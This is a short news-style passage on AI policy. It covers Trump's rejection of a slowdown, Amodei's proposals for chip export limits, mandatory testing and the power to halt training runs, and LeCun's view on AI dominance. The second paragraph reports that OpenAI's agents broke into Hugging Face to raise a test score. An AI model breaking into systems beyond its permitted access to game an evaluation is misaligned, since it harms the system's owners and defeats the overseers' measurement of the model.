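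President Trump objected for a different reason, saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he thought fears about AI were overblown. Amodei also wants to keep the lead over China, and opposes a general halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would protect the lead by limiting chip exports and use some of it for safety work. He wants laws that require risk assessments before training and internal use, require outside testing, limit the speed of AI-assisted AI development, and let authorities stop a dangerous training run.

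In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score on a test. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, rejects the assumption that greater intelligence brings a desire to dominate people. He may be right, but the attack did not depend on such a desire.
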